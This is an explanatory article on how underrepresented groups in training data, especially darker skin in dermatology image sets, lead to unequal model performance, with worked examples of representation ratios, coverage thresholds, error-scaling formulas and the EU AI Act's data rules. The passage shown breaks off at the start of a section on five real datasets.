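# Groups missing from training data: how underrepresentation leads to unequal performance, and what representation ratios and fairness metrics can show

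## What it means for a dataset to leave people out

A machine-learning model learns from examples. To build one that tells cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones, engineers gather thousands of photographs of lesions that doctors have diagnosed, then adjust the model so that its answers match the doctors' as often as possible. A group that rarely appears in those photographs has little influence on the result, and the model may be less accurate for its members than for everyone else. Researchers call this shortage of examples underrepresentation, or representation bias.

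HAM10000 is a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions from Austria and Australia, and developers widely use it to train and compare classifiers. About 5% of its images show darker skin, according to *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025). In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues tested a classifier trained on HAM10000. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.92 on images from HAM10000. They also tested it on 440 photographs of biopsy-diagnosed lesions from Stanford's clinics, nearly all on either light or dark skin. Its AUC was 0.72 on light skin and 0.57 on dark skin.

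The lack of dark skin in the training data can't explain the whole difference, because the AUC also fell by 0.20 on light skin, which is plentiful in HAM10000. The type of image and the choice of cases may also have contributed. The Stanford pictures were ordinary clinic snapshots, usually taken with a smartphone, and they included rare diseases and lesions doubtful enough for a doctor to biopsy. Working out how much of the drop comes from missing groups requires a few terms.

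### Training sets, test sets and shares

A model learns from a set of examples called the training set. Engineers hold back other examples, the test set, and use them after training to count the model's mistakes. Both sets often come from one collection, split at random, so a group missing from the collection is missing from both, and the test score doesn't measure how well the model performs for that group. The 0.92 for HAM10000 was a score of this kind.

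*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) defines two shares for each group. A group's allocation is its share of the training set, so a group with 50 of 1,000 examples has an allocation of 0.05. Its prevalence is its share of the population the model will serve. (Here the word never has its medical meaning of how common a disease is.) The representation ratio is allocation divided by prevalence, and a group is underrepresented when its ratio is below 1. But Rolf and colleagues call numerical inclusion an imperfect proxy for representation.

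Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of this sort for skin images in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, pooling 29 public collections into 1,135,082 images. They sorted skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images and 43.8% of the worldwide baseline of dermatology patients, a representation ratio of about 0.13. The ratio depends heavily on the population used for comparison. Morales-Forero and colleagues think HAM10000's mix of roughly 20 light-skinned images to each dark one may well match the population it came from, which would put its ratio near 1. Comparing the same images with the patients of a clinic in Bogotá would give a much lower ratio.

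The last term is the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts. Base rates can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to data collection. Morales-Forero and colleagues cite a melanoma incidence of 22 per 100,000 among lighter-skinned people and 0.9 per 100,000 among darker-skinned people. So a dataset could include many darker-skinned patients but very few examples of the melanomas a model has to learn to detect in them.

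### Four kinds of omission

A group can be absent altogether. In the pooled skin images, Gröger and colleagues found the cell for children with the darkest skin types "effectively empty". A model trained on those images has almost no examples of childhood eczema on dark skin. It can only apply what it learned from adults and lighter-skinned children, and how well that works depends on how similar the cases look.

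More often a group is present but makes up a small share of the dataset, and similar shares can mean very different numbers of images. Dark skin makes up 5.8% of the pooled archive, or about 66,000 images, and 5% of HAM10000, or about 500. The archive therefore gives a model more than a hundred times as many images of dark skin to learn from.

A dataset can also look balanced overall while underrepresenting a subgroup. Women account for 43.7% of the pooled images, which is close to parity, but Gröger and colleagues identify women over 50 as a subgroup where the imbalance is worse. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Bias in Data*, give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 60. Its designers may sample evenly by age and still end up with proportionately few pregnant people over 40. Such gaps are easy to miss because combining attributes quickly increases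 the number of subgroups. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands already make 48 subgroups, and some can be empty even when the dataset looks balanced on each attribute alone. Gröger and colleagues also report that the range of diseases shown in the 66,000 images of dark skin has stayed close to zero for years, while the range shown on light skin has kept growing.

In the remaining kind of omission, a dataset includes people but leaves out a fact about them, usually their skin type. A March 2026 review of reviews, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, identified 35 public skin datasets, three of which included skin tone. HAM10000 does not record it, so nobody can use its test images to measure a model's error on dark skin. Gröger and colleagues had to train a model to predict the skin type in nearly every image in their archive. Their 5.8%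 is therefore an estimate, though the minority of images with a recorded skin type shows a similar skew.

The missing fact may also be the outcome itself. The Stanford photographs exist because a doctor decided to biopsy each lesion. For patients whose lesions nobody biopsied there is no confirmed answer, and if doctors biopsy one group less readily, that group loses examples even though its members visited the same clinic. (An outcome that is on file but wrong is a separate fault, label bias, which matters later when the question is cause.)

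### Too little data, or too little of one group

A model can fail a group because the whole dataset is small or because the dataset is short of that group in particular. Writers have often used "sampling bias" for both. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, separate them. Let D stand for the performance gap, the difference between the two groups on some chosen error measure, for a model that averages over many training sets of the same make-up. Then:

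- Sample size bias = D(training sets of size m) − D(training sets of unlimited size)
- Underrepresentation bias = D(training sets with the actual group mix) − D(training sets of the same total size with the population's mix)

In practice nobody has unlimited data, so for the first formula Zhioua and colleagues also allow the largest training set available as the yardstick.

Suppose the population is 80% group A and 20% group B. One team collects 100 examples, 80 from A and 20 from B. Another collects 1,000, with 980 from A and 20 from B. Both datasets have 20 examples from B, but B's representation ratio is 1 in the small one and 0.1 in the large one. The small dataset can have only sample size bias, and the natural remedy is to collect more examples from both groups. The large dataset can be compared with one that has 800 examples from A and 200 from B. Any change in the performance gap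 between the groups from one dataset to the other is underrepresentation bias.

Both definitions compare models' errors rather than counting group members. A group can therefore have a representation ratio of 0.1 and an underrepresentation bias of zero, if the model does no worse for that group than a model trained on a proportionate dataset would. Either bias can also be negative. Zhioua and colleagues ran both experiments on three standard datasets, drawing 30 training sets at each size or mix. In some mixes, only about one record in a thousand came from the smaller group. When the data already contained a large disparity between the groups, small or unbalanced training sets tended to understate it. A pilot model built on a few hundred records can therefore look fairer than the full system will be.

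### Why people go missing

Some groups make up a small share of the population. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that about 7% of the US population is of Asian descent and 75% is White, so a random sample has about ten White people for each Asian person. The representation ratio is 1 and the sampling is sound, but the model still gets fewer examples of Asian people.

A dataset also leaves out people whom its collection method doesn't reach. A researcher who mails a survey only to addresses near downtown Chicago will not hear from the rest of the city. SCIN, one of the 29 skin collections in the pooled archive, recruited people in the United States through Google Search ads, which can only bring in people who search the web. The archive as a whole comes almost entirely from North America, Western Europe and Australia.

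People whom data collectors can reach may still decline to share their data. Shahbazi and colleagues note that patients differ in their willingness to share health data. Children cannot easily consent for themselves, and Gröger and colleagues name stricter consent and privacy rules as one likely reason why under-18s make up 3.0% of the images, compared with 31.2% of their baseline. The other reason they give is that skin-cancer archives dominate the pool, and skin cancer is uncommon in children.

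Most datasets are also "found data", which someone collected for another purpose and a model builder later reused. A clinic's files, for example, include only people who got to the clinic. Morales-Forero and colleagues list limited access to care among the causes of late skin-cancer diagnosis in darker-skinned patients. The same obstacle would keep those patients' early lesions out of any archive that draws on clinic records.

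Filtering can remove people from a dataset after it has been collected. Builders of image models scrape billions of captioned pictures from the web and keep those that pass an automatic quality check, often a score from CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits its picture. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited this step on a large public pool of web images and found that the filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions. A count of the raw data alone would miss these exclusions.

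### Reading a model's errors from a table

Whether any of this hurts a group depends on the model's mistakes, and a table of predictions against outcomes sets those out. Take 100 people with one lesion each, 10 of which are cancers. For realistic error rates, Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found that the models flagged 91% of cancers and correctly passed 64% of harmless lesions. In round numbers:

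| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the lesion | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| Model does not flag it | 1 | 58 | 59 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The first column shows that the model flagged 9 of the 10 people with cancer, so its true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is 90%. The second column shows that it also flagged 32 of the 90 healthy people, a false positive rate of about 36%. The top row shows that 9 of the 41 people it flagged had cancer, so its precision is 22%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because this model was right about 67 of the 100 people, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 90 and miss every cancer.

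To compare groups, an auditor draws up one table for each. In the Stanford test, a classifier called DeepDerm caught about 34 of 49 cancers on light skin (a true positive rate of 0.69) and about 11 of 48 on dark skin (0.23).

Precision needs more care because it depends on the base rate of cancer as well as on the model. Morales-Forero and colleagues tested classifiers trained on HAM10000 on 165 images from Bogotá. One classifier had a precision of 0.897 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin, a gap they present as strong evidence of bias. Its true positive rates, 0.886 and 0.789, did not differ significantly. These figures imply 19 cancers among the 58 images of darker skin and at least 75 among the 107 of lighter skin, or base rates of about 33% and at least 70%. A model that caught 80% of cancers and wrongly flagged 40% of harmless lesions in both groups would have a precision of 0.82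 at a base rate of 70% and 0.50 at 33%. The difference in base rates alone could therefore explain much of the reported gap. Low precision means that many of the lesions flagged as cancer are harmless, although Morales-Forero and colleagues at one point describe it as cancers being misclassified as benign. A later section discusses competing definitions of fairness, which differ on which of these rates should be equal across groups.

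### Three questions for an audit

Researchers can find out who is missing from a dataset by comparing it with a population, without using a model. The count by Gröger and colleagues is an example.

To find out which groups a model performs worse for, an auditor needs the working model and a test set with enough people from each group, but doesn't need the training data. Tjiu and Lu found six studies that split their results by skin tone. The pooled AUC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

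A model may perform worse on an underrepresented group without the underrepresentation being the cause, and for skin images the causal link is less certain than it appears. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on skin cancers and tested it on conditions such as eczema and infections, which were largely missing from its training set. Its balanced accuracy (the average share it got right across categories) dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. When they held the mix of diseases roughly fixed and varied skin tone, the gap between the best-served and worst-served tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the direction was inconsistent, with one model doing worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest. The skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group, too few to rule out a consistent effect of skin tone, and all the images came from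 the United States.

Other results also don't fit a simple rule. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), a model trained on the lightest skin types correctly identified psoriasis in 75.3% of cases on the darkest skin but only 49.5% on intermediate skin, the reverse of what a shortage of dark skin would predict. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a subgroup's share of the training data is crucial to its performance in some cases and makes no difference in others. But *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, notes that further training on diverse images narrowed the gap that Daneshjou and colleagues had found, so missing images probably caused some of that gap. How much harm comes from missing images of dark skin, and how much from missing diseases, matters to anyone deciding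 how to spend a budget. If missing diseases cause most of it, photographing the same few cancers on darker skin would raise the representation ratio but leave a dark-skinned patient with eczema about as badly served as before.

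## Counting who is in the data, and against which population

A representation ratio depends on which population the auditor compares the data against, so the auditor has to be able to defend that choice.

### From a population to a count

An auditor first describes the people the model will serve, including which hospitals or countries will use it, in which years, and whether it will be applied to everyone or only to patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the disease. This description is best written before the auditor opens the dataset, because someone who has already seen the figures may choose a population that matches them.

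Next the auditor chooses the groups. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, recommend choosing them for their relevance to society, the field and the particular use. Some groups, such as age groups, also need a cut-off. Health studies have separated younger from older patients at ages from 45 to 75. Changing the cut-off changes the size of both groups, so the auditor needs to use the same cut-off for the dataset and the reference population.

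Each record then needs a group label, which may come from the person, a clinician, a linked register or a guess. Once the records are labelled, the auditor should count people as well as files, because 600 photographs of darker skin may come from 600 patients or from 60, and repeat pictures of one lesion add little information.

The comparison requires knowing the group's share of the population. A census usually gives this for age and sex, but figures for skin type, or for patients with a rare disease, may be rough estimates or may not exist. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose make-up is unknown. Showing that a dataset does not match the population is easier, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) note in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, because one attribute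 with the wrong proportions is enough.

### The measures and their formulas

Write n_A and n_B for the number of people from each group in the dataset, a for B's allocation and p for its prevalence.

- Group size ratio = n_B / n_A
- Difference in shares = a − p
- Representation ratio = a / p
- Participation-to-prevalence ratio = B's share of trial participants / B's share of people with the disease
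- Coverage = every combination of attributes contains more than k people, for some chosen k

The group size ratio compares groups within a dataset, without reference to an outside population. Shahbazi and colleagues call it the representation rate and set a threshold that the ratio should reach for every pair of groups. With a threshold of 0.8, a dataset of 1,000 people in which women are the smaller group needs at least 445 women.

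The difference in shares and the representation ratio use the same two numbers but can rank problems differently. A group with 49% of the data and 50% of the population is one percentage point short, and so is a group with 0.5% of the data and 1.5% of the population, but their representation ratios are 0.98 and 0.33. The ratio shows more clearly when a small group is nearly absent, but it is unstable when the population share p is tiny, because a small error in p changes it a lot.

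Researchers who study clinical trials use the participation-to-prevalence ratio, most often to check whether trials enrol enough women. It is a representation ratio whose reference population is the people with the disease, and by convention a value between 0.8 and 1.2 counts as adequate. (The similar-sounding impact ratio compares how often a model selects people from each group, and belongs with the fairness definitions.)

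Coverage is an absolute count. If the threshold k is 100, Shahbazi and colleagues' dataset of 1,000 people needs only about 100 women, far fewer than the 445 above. They cite a rule of thumb of about 30 examples and another of 20 to 50 for each minority subgroup, but say k depends on the application. Choosing k well requires knowing how quickly a model's error falls as examples are added, which the next section works out.

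For an attribute with several categories, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest Shannon entropy, −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of the dataset in category i. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two groups scores 1 and a 94-to-6 split scores 0.33. For a continuous attribute such as age, they suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the dataset and the population. If 60% of the dataset but only 40% of the population is under 50, the statistic is at least 0.20.

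### One dataset against three populations

Suppose a hospital group has records of 10,000 patients, 600 of them in B. B's allocation is 6% and the group size ratio is 600 / 9,400, or 0.064. Here is the same dataset against three possible reference populations:

| Reference population | B's share of it | B patients in a proportionate 10,000 | Difference in shares | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
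| The nation | 12% | 1,200 | −6 points | 0.5 |
| The region | 5% | 500 | +1 point | 1.2 |
| People with the disease | 20% | 2,000 | −14 points | 0.3 |

If hospitals in the region will use the model on all their patients, the regional row applies and B is slightly overrepresented. If a company will sell the model nationwide, the national row applies. If the model will choose treatments for people who already have the disease, the ratio is 0.3.

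The reference population is harder to choose for a screening tool, because the tool is used on both healthy and sick people but learns what the disease looks like from the sick. Its auditor should make two comparisons, since a dataset can pass one and fail the other: B's share of all records against its share of the general population, and B's share of confirmed cases against its share of people with the disease.

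The dataset has 600 fewer B patients than it would if it matched the national share of 12%, but adding 600 would not close the gap, because each new record also enlarges the total. Solving (600 + x) / (10,000 + x) = 0.12 shows that the dataset needs 682 more B patients. To match the population that is 20% B, it needs 1,750 more.

Chance can also skew the representation ratio when the dataset is small. If B is 12% of the nation and a researcher draws 100 people at random, the sample will include six or fewer B members, a ratio of 0.5 or less, about 4% of the time. A ratio of 0.5 in so small a sample is therefore weak evidence of a flawed collection method. In a sample of 10,000, chance could not plausibly produce that ratio.

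### The Lifelines cohort

Vethman and colleagues used data from Lifelines, a health study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands, to train models that predict diabetes and cardiovascular disease. People classed as non-Western migrants in Dutch statistics make up 1.3% of the cohort, compared with 3.2% of the population in the north, nearly 15% in the country as a whole and over 25% in its larger cities. The representation ratio is therefore about 0.41 for the region, 0.09 for the country and 0.05 or less for the cities.

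The national ratio is the product of two others. The first, 1.3/3.2 = 0.41, compares the cohort with its region and reflects who joined the study. The second, 3.2/15 = 0.21, compares the region with the country and reflects where the study took place. Even if Lifelines had recruited migrants in proportion to their numbers in the north, its national ratio would be only 0.21.

Lifelines began its measurements in 2006, while the national share comes from a 2024 publication by the Dutch statistics office, so part of the gap may reflect changes in the population since people enrolled. The recent national figure is still the relevant comparison for a model that doctors would use today.

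Migrants make up 1.3% of the cohort, or about 2,200 people, which is far above any of the coverage thresholds. But only 1.02% of participants developed diabetes between the first measurement and the follow-up. At that rate, there would be about 22 cases among migrants. Vethman and colleagues concluded that the cohort lacked the diversity for a reliable analysis by ethnicity. They studied gender, age and education instead, and so did not analyze migrants, the group with the lowest count, separately.

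### Balanced totals and empty combinations

To see how large a gap balanced totals can hide, take an invented collection of 1,200 skin images, one per person:

| | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 295 | 300 | 5 | 600 |
| Men | 105 | 100 | 395 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |

A collection of 1,200 images can have equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of each of three skin types, but only five images of women with dark skin. If the model's users divide evenly across the six combinations of sex and skin type, a proportionate collection would have 200 images of these women, so their representation ratio is 5/200, or 0.025. Such a gap can arise when a builder merges sources, such as a women's clinic with mostly lighter-skinned patients and an army hospital with mostly darker-skinned men.

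Checking every combination quickly becomes laborious. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 complete combinations, but an auditor also wants to count broader groups, such as women with type VI skin at any age. Allowing "any" as an extra value for each attribute gives 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 patterns to count. Ten attributes with four values each give nearly ten million patterns.

Shahbazi and colleagues describe a way to shorten the search. If a broad group falls below the threshold, every narrower group within it does too, so an algorithm can start with the broadest groups and, when one fails, skip the groups inside it. It reports only the broadest failures, called maximal uncovered patterns. In the table above, with k at 30, the only one is women with dark skin. Splitting those five women by age would add rows to the list without adding information. A person still has to review the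 results, because the software will also flag combinations that cannot exist, such as pregnant men.

Underrepresentation is harder to correct than to detect. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a 2020 project to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large public image collection used to train many vision models. The project's developers could balance only one attribute at a time because combining race and gender left too few pictures in some categories.

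### Missing, guessed and disputed labels

All of this assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Suppose that in the hospital example another 1,500 of the 10,000 patients have no recorded group. Group B then has between 600 and 2,100 members, and its representation ratio against the national share of 12% is between 0.5 and 1.75. An auditor who drops the unlabelled records gets 600 / 8,500, or 7.1%, and a ratio of 0.59. This estimate is correct only if patients with missing labels have the same mix of groups as everyone else. This may not hold, because patients who distrust the hospital may be less willing to state their group, and distrust may be more common in one group.

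Guessing the labels, as Gröger and colleagues did for skin type, introduces a different error. Other auditors use tools that infer ethnicity from surnames or addresses. Suppose one of these tools correctly labels 90% of B's members but wrongly assigns 5% of A's members to B. If the dataset has 600 people from B and 9,400 from A, the tool labels 540 + 470 = 1,010 people as B, nearly half of whom belong to A. B's apparent share of the dataset is then 10.1% instead of 6%, which raises its ratio against the national population from 0.5 to 0.84.

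An auditor who knows the tool's two error rates can undo this for the total:

true share = (apparent share − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = (0.101 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.06

The correction doesn't identify which people the tool misclassified, so it cannot fix a comparison of model errors between the groups. It also depends on error rates measured on people whose group was known, and those rates may not hold for other images. For example, a tool tested on clear studio portraits may do worse on clinic snapshots.

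Labels can also be complete and accurate by their own definition when that definition is open to dispute. In the Lifelines rounds that Vethman and colleagues analysed, participants could answer male or female or leave the question blank. Nobody can count gender-diverse people from those answers, and some analysts' practice of treating a blank as a third gender has drawn criticism. Lifelines widened the options in its third round, between 2019 and 2023. Ethnic categories raise a similar problem. Vethman and colleagues point out that a person may identify as Black, Brown and Western at the same time. If a dataset lets people choose several categories and the census allows only one, each group's share of the dataset is not comparable with its share of the census.

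Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, argue that calling one set of people representative of another rests on a more basic assumption, that members of a category are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. The category "non-Western migrant", for example, includes people with family roots in dozens of countries. A cohort could reach a ratio of 1 for the category while including almost nobody from most of those countries.

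### What "representative" can mean

When dataset builders call their data representative, they may mean that it has the same makeup as the population, that it has equal numbers from each group, or that it has enough examples from every group. These aims require different datasets.

The miniature is the oldest of the three in statistics. Chasalow and Levy trace it to Anders Kiaer, a Norwegian statistician who in 1895 proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen sample could replace a full count. Kiaer compared the sample and the population to a small barrel and a large one. If scoops from both look the same in every direction, studying the small barrel supports conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy consider it impossible for a sample to match the population on every variable at once, because nobody can check all the variables and the match would also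 have to hold for their combinations.

Statisticians tried to get around this by matching the sample to the population on a few known variables and assuming that the unknown ones would then match too. For example, to estimate the average length of people's right arms, one could pick people whose left arms are of average length. The estimate would be close because the two lengths are strongly correlated. Correlations in real surveys were weaker, so the method worked less well. An auditor who finds that a dataset matches the census on age and sex faces the same problem. The match is evidence that the dataset is representative in income, disease severity or skin type only to the extent that these correlate with age and sex.

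In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman used the word "representative" to describe the method of drawing a sample rather than the sample itself. Under this definition, a sample can be lopsided if researchers know each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. The builders of most machine-learning datasets can't do this, because they collected whatever data was available and don't know anyone's chance of selection.

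Another ideal is to have equal numbers from each group, but as Shahbazi and colleagues point out, a dataset can't do this and also match a population whose groups differ in size. If B is 12% of the population, a dataset split evenly between A and B has a representation ratio of 4.2 for B and 0.57 for A. By the definition used so far, A is now underrepresented, even if it has 5,000 people in the data.

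Most dataset builders seem to aim for coverage, meaning enough data on everyone. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and recorded every sense in which each one called its data representative. Coverage appeared in 66 papers, and the idea of a miniature of the population appeared in 15. Ten papers called their data representative without giving a reason. At ICCV 2021, a computer-vision conference, 27 of 32 such papers used the coverage sense and ten used the miniature sense. An audit that relies on the representation ratio alone may therefore fail a dataset for not matching the population's proportions when its builders never aimed to match them.

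When a dataset includes extra people from small groups to improve coverage, its averages no longer describe the population. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, an evenly split dataset has a rate of 15%, while a population that is 12% B has a rate of 11.2%. Weighting can correct this. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts that used a US survey with extra Black, Hispanic and young adult participants. The survey included enough people from each of these groups to study them separately, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the civilian population so that the totals still described the country.

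*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines a dataset as representative if someone can use it to build an accurate model for the target population. This is probably the sense that matters most to the people a model serves, but establishing it requires training and testing a model, because counting the people in the dataset is not enough.

### What EU law requires

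"Representative" is also a legal term in the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current rule for data used to train, tune and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used, and must take account of where and in what setting it will be used. Several datasets may meet the standard in combination.

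Providers must also look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, act on what they find, and identify gaps in the data. The article sets no minimum ratio or count and doesn't list the groups to check. It does affect the choice of reference population, because its standard depends on the system's intended use. The company in the worked example that sells its model nationwide could therefore hardly defend a dataset that is 6% B by pointing to a region where B is 5% of the population. Ceccon and colleagues complain that rules of this kind leave entirely undefined how to detect bias in practice.

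Counting people by ethnicity or health requires data that EU privacy law protects especially strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, moved the relevant exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and record why they needed it. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion makes it hard to repeat a count later, so providers would benefit from saving the anonymous totals.

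The amendment extended the same exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, without requiring them to check for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for a narrow scope and firm safeguards. Article 4a already applies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

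The duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which normally include medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in June 2026 Parliament and Council adopted amended rules that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

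The delay occurred partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development.

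## How too few examples raise a group's error

A shortage of examples from group B can raise a model's error for B in two ways. The model may have too few examples to learn B's pattern precisely, a problem that depends on the number of B examples. Or the model may use a single rule for everyone that mainly fits group A, a problem that depends on B's share of the data. Adding more data in the same proportions reduces the first problem but not the second, so anyone who finds a performance gap needs to know which problem is causing it.

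### Too few examples to learn from

Rolf and colleagues describe a model's error on group g with this formula:

error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together. (The p is an exponent, unrelated to the prevalence p of the previous section.)

- σ²·n_g^(−p) is the part of the error that only the group's own examples reduce. The constant σ² sets its size and p sets how fast it falls. Halving it takes four times as many examples at p = 0.5, and 32 times as many at p = 0.2.
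- τ²·n^(−q) is the part that examples from any group reduce, because some of what the model has to learn is the same for everyone.
- δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

If engineers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because B's model is never trained on A's examples. If group membership makes no difference to the outcome and the model reflects that, σ is zero and every example is equally useful. Most cases lie between these. Rolf and colleagues analyze one in which both groups share a linear formula with d features but have different baselines. As a fraction of the unavoidable noise, the extra error for group g is about 1/n_g for its own baseline plus d/n for the shared part. With 1,000 examples, 20 of them from B, and ten features, that comes to 0.05 + 0.01, so B's error is about 6% above the noise. B's error is this low because the model can learn nearly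 all of the formula from A's examples.

The earlier hospital group, with 9,400 patients from A and 600 from B, provides a less favourable case. We assume that nothing carries over between the groups (τ = 0) and that σ² = 2, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for both.

| | Examples | Error | Examples × 100 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,400 | 7.1% | 940,000 | 5.2% |
| Group B | 600 | 13.2% | 60,000 | 5.8% |

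The gap shrinks from 6.1 percentage points to 0.6, although the group size ratio is 0.064 in both datasets. A ratio therefore doesn't determine how much error of this kind a group has.

The formula also gives a way to choose the coverage threshold k, the minimum number of examples for each group. Rearranged for τ = 0, it becomes

k = (σ² / (target error − δ))^(1/p)

With the constants above, reducing the error for B to 10% requires 1,600 examples from B, and reducing it to 6% requires 40,000. No number of examples can reduce it to 5%. At the rule-of-thumb threshold of 30 examples, the predicted error is 42%, though the formula may not hold for a group that small. Rolf and colleagues apply it only above a minimum group size, which they set between 50 and 2,500 depending on the dataset.

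### One rule for two groups

Suppose a model flags everyone whose test score is above a cutoff, t. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups. Members of A have the disease if they score above 4, and members of B if they score above 6, but the model has to use the same t for everybody.

If t lies between 4 and 6, the model misses the members of A who score between 4 and t, which is (t − 4)/10 of the group. It wrongly flags the members of B who score between t and 6, or (6 − t)/10 of them. When A supplies 90% of the data, the total error is

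0.9 × (t − 4)/10 + 0.1 × (6 − t)/10 = 0.08t − 0.30

This rises with t, so training settles on the lowest sensible value, 4.

| B's share of the data | Best cutoff | Error for A | Error for B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 4 | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | anywhere from 4 to 6 | 0–20% | 20–0% | 10% |
| 60% | 6 | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 90% | 6 | 20% | 0% | 2% |

The model's errors are all in group B until B becomes the majority, and then they are all in group A. A million more examples in the same proportions would only make the estimate of the cutoff, 4, more precise. If the model's inputs include group membership, it can use the right cutoff for each group and make no mistakes. The scaling formula can't represent this situation because its δ is constant, while the error from using one cutoff for both groups depends on their shares of the data.

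The sudden switch at 50% happens because the model minimises the number of mistakes. Many models instead minimise squared distances, which makes the best compromise a weighted average of the two cutoffs. With a 90 to 10 split, this average is 4.2, which gives B an error of 18% and A an error of 2%. For linear regression, *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) proves a limit on how far a shared model can be from the majority's best model. The limit tightens as the majority grows relative to the minority, and as the majority's features vary more than the minority's, so members of B get a model close to A's.

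An auditor can often tell imprecision from compromise by retraining the model on random subsets of increasing size, keeping each group's share the same. If the gap in error between groups keeps shrinking as the subsets grow, imprecision is the likelier cause. If the gap levels off, adding more data with the same group shares won't close it.

### What share of the data a small group should supply

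Rolf and colleagues show that, under their formula, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up more than 10% of the training data for the best average accuracy.

Let w_A and w_B be the groups' shares of the population and a_A and a_B their shares of the training set. Only the first term of the formula depends on how a fixed total of n examples is divided, so the task is to minimise

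w_A·σ_A²·(a_A·n)^(−p) + w_B·σ_B²·(a_B·n)^(−p)

At the best division, swapping one example from A for one from B gains exactly as much as it loses. Setting the two slopes equal gives

w_A·σ_A²·a_A^(−(p+1)) = w_B·σ_B²·a_B^(−(p+1))

so each group's share of the data should be proportional to (w·σ²)^(1/(p+1)). With p = 1 and the same σ² for both groups, this is the square root of the population share:

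a_B = √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 0.25

Group B, the 10% group, should supply 25% of the data, a representation ratio of 2.5. Extra examples have diminishing returns, and A already has so many that losing some raises its error only slightly. Compared with a proportionate dataset, the first term of the error falls by 60% for B and rises by 20% for A, and the population average of that term falls by 20%. An equal split would return the average to its level in the proportionate dataset.

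The share of the data that B should supply depends on the constants. It is 19% at p = 0.5, and 40% at p = 1 if B's σ² is four times A's. The derivation also assumes that p is the same for both groups, and it leaves out compromise. In the cutoff example, raising B from 10% to 25% of the data would not help.

### Shares and errors in five real datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions from patients under and over 55, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with less and more schooling, and US census records of women and men. For each dataset, they kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, with ten repeats.

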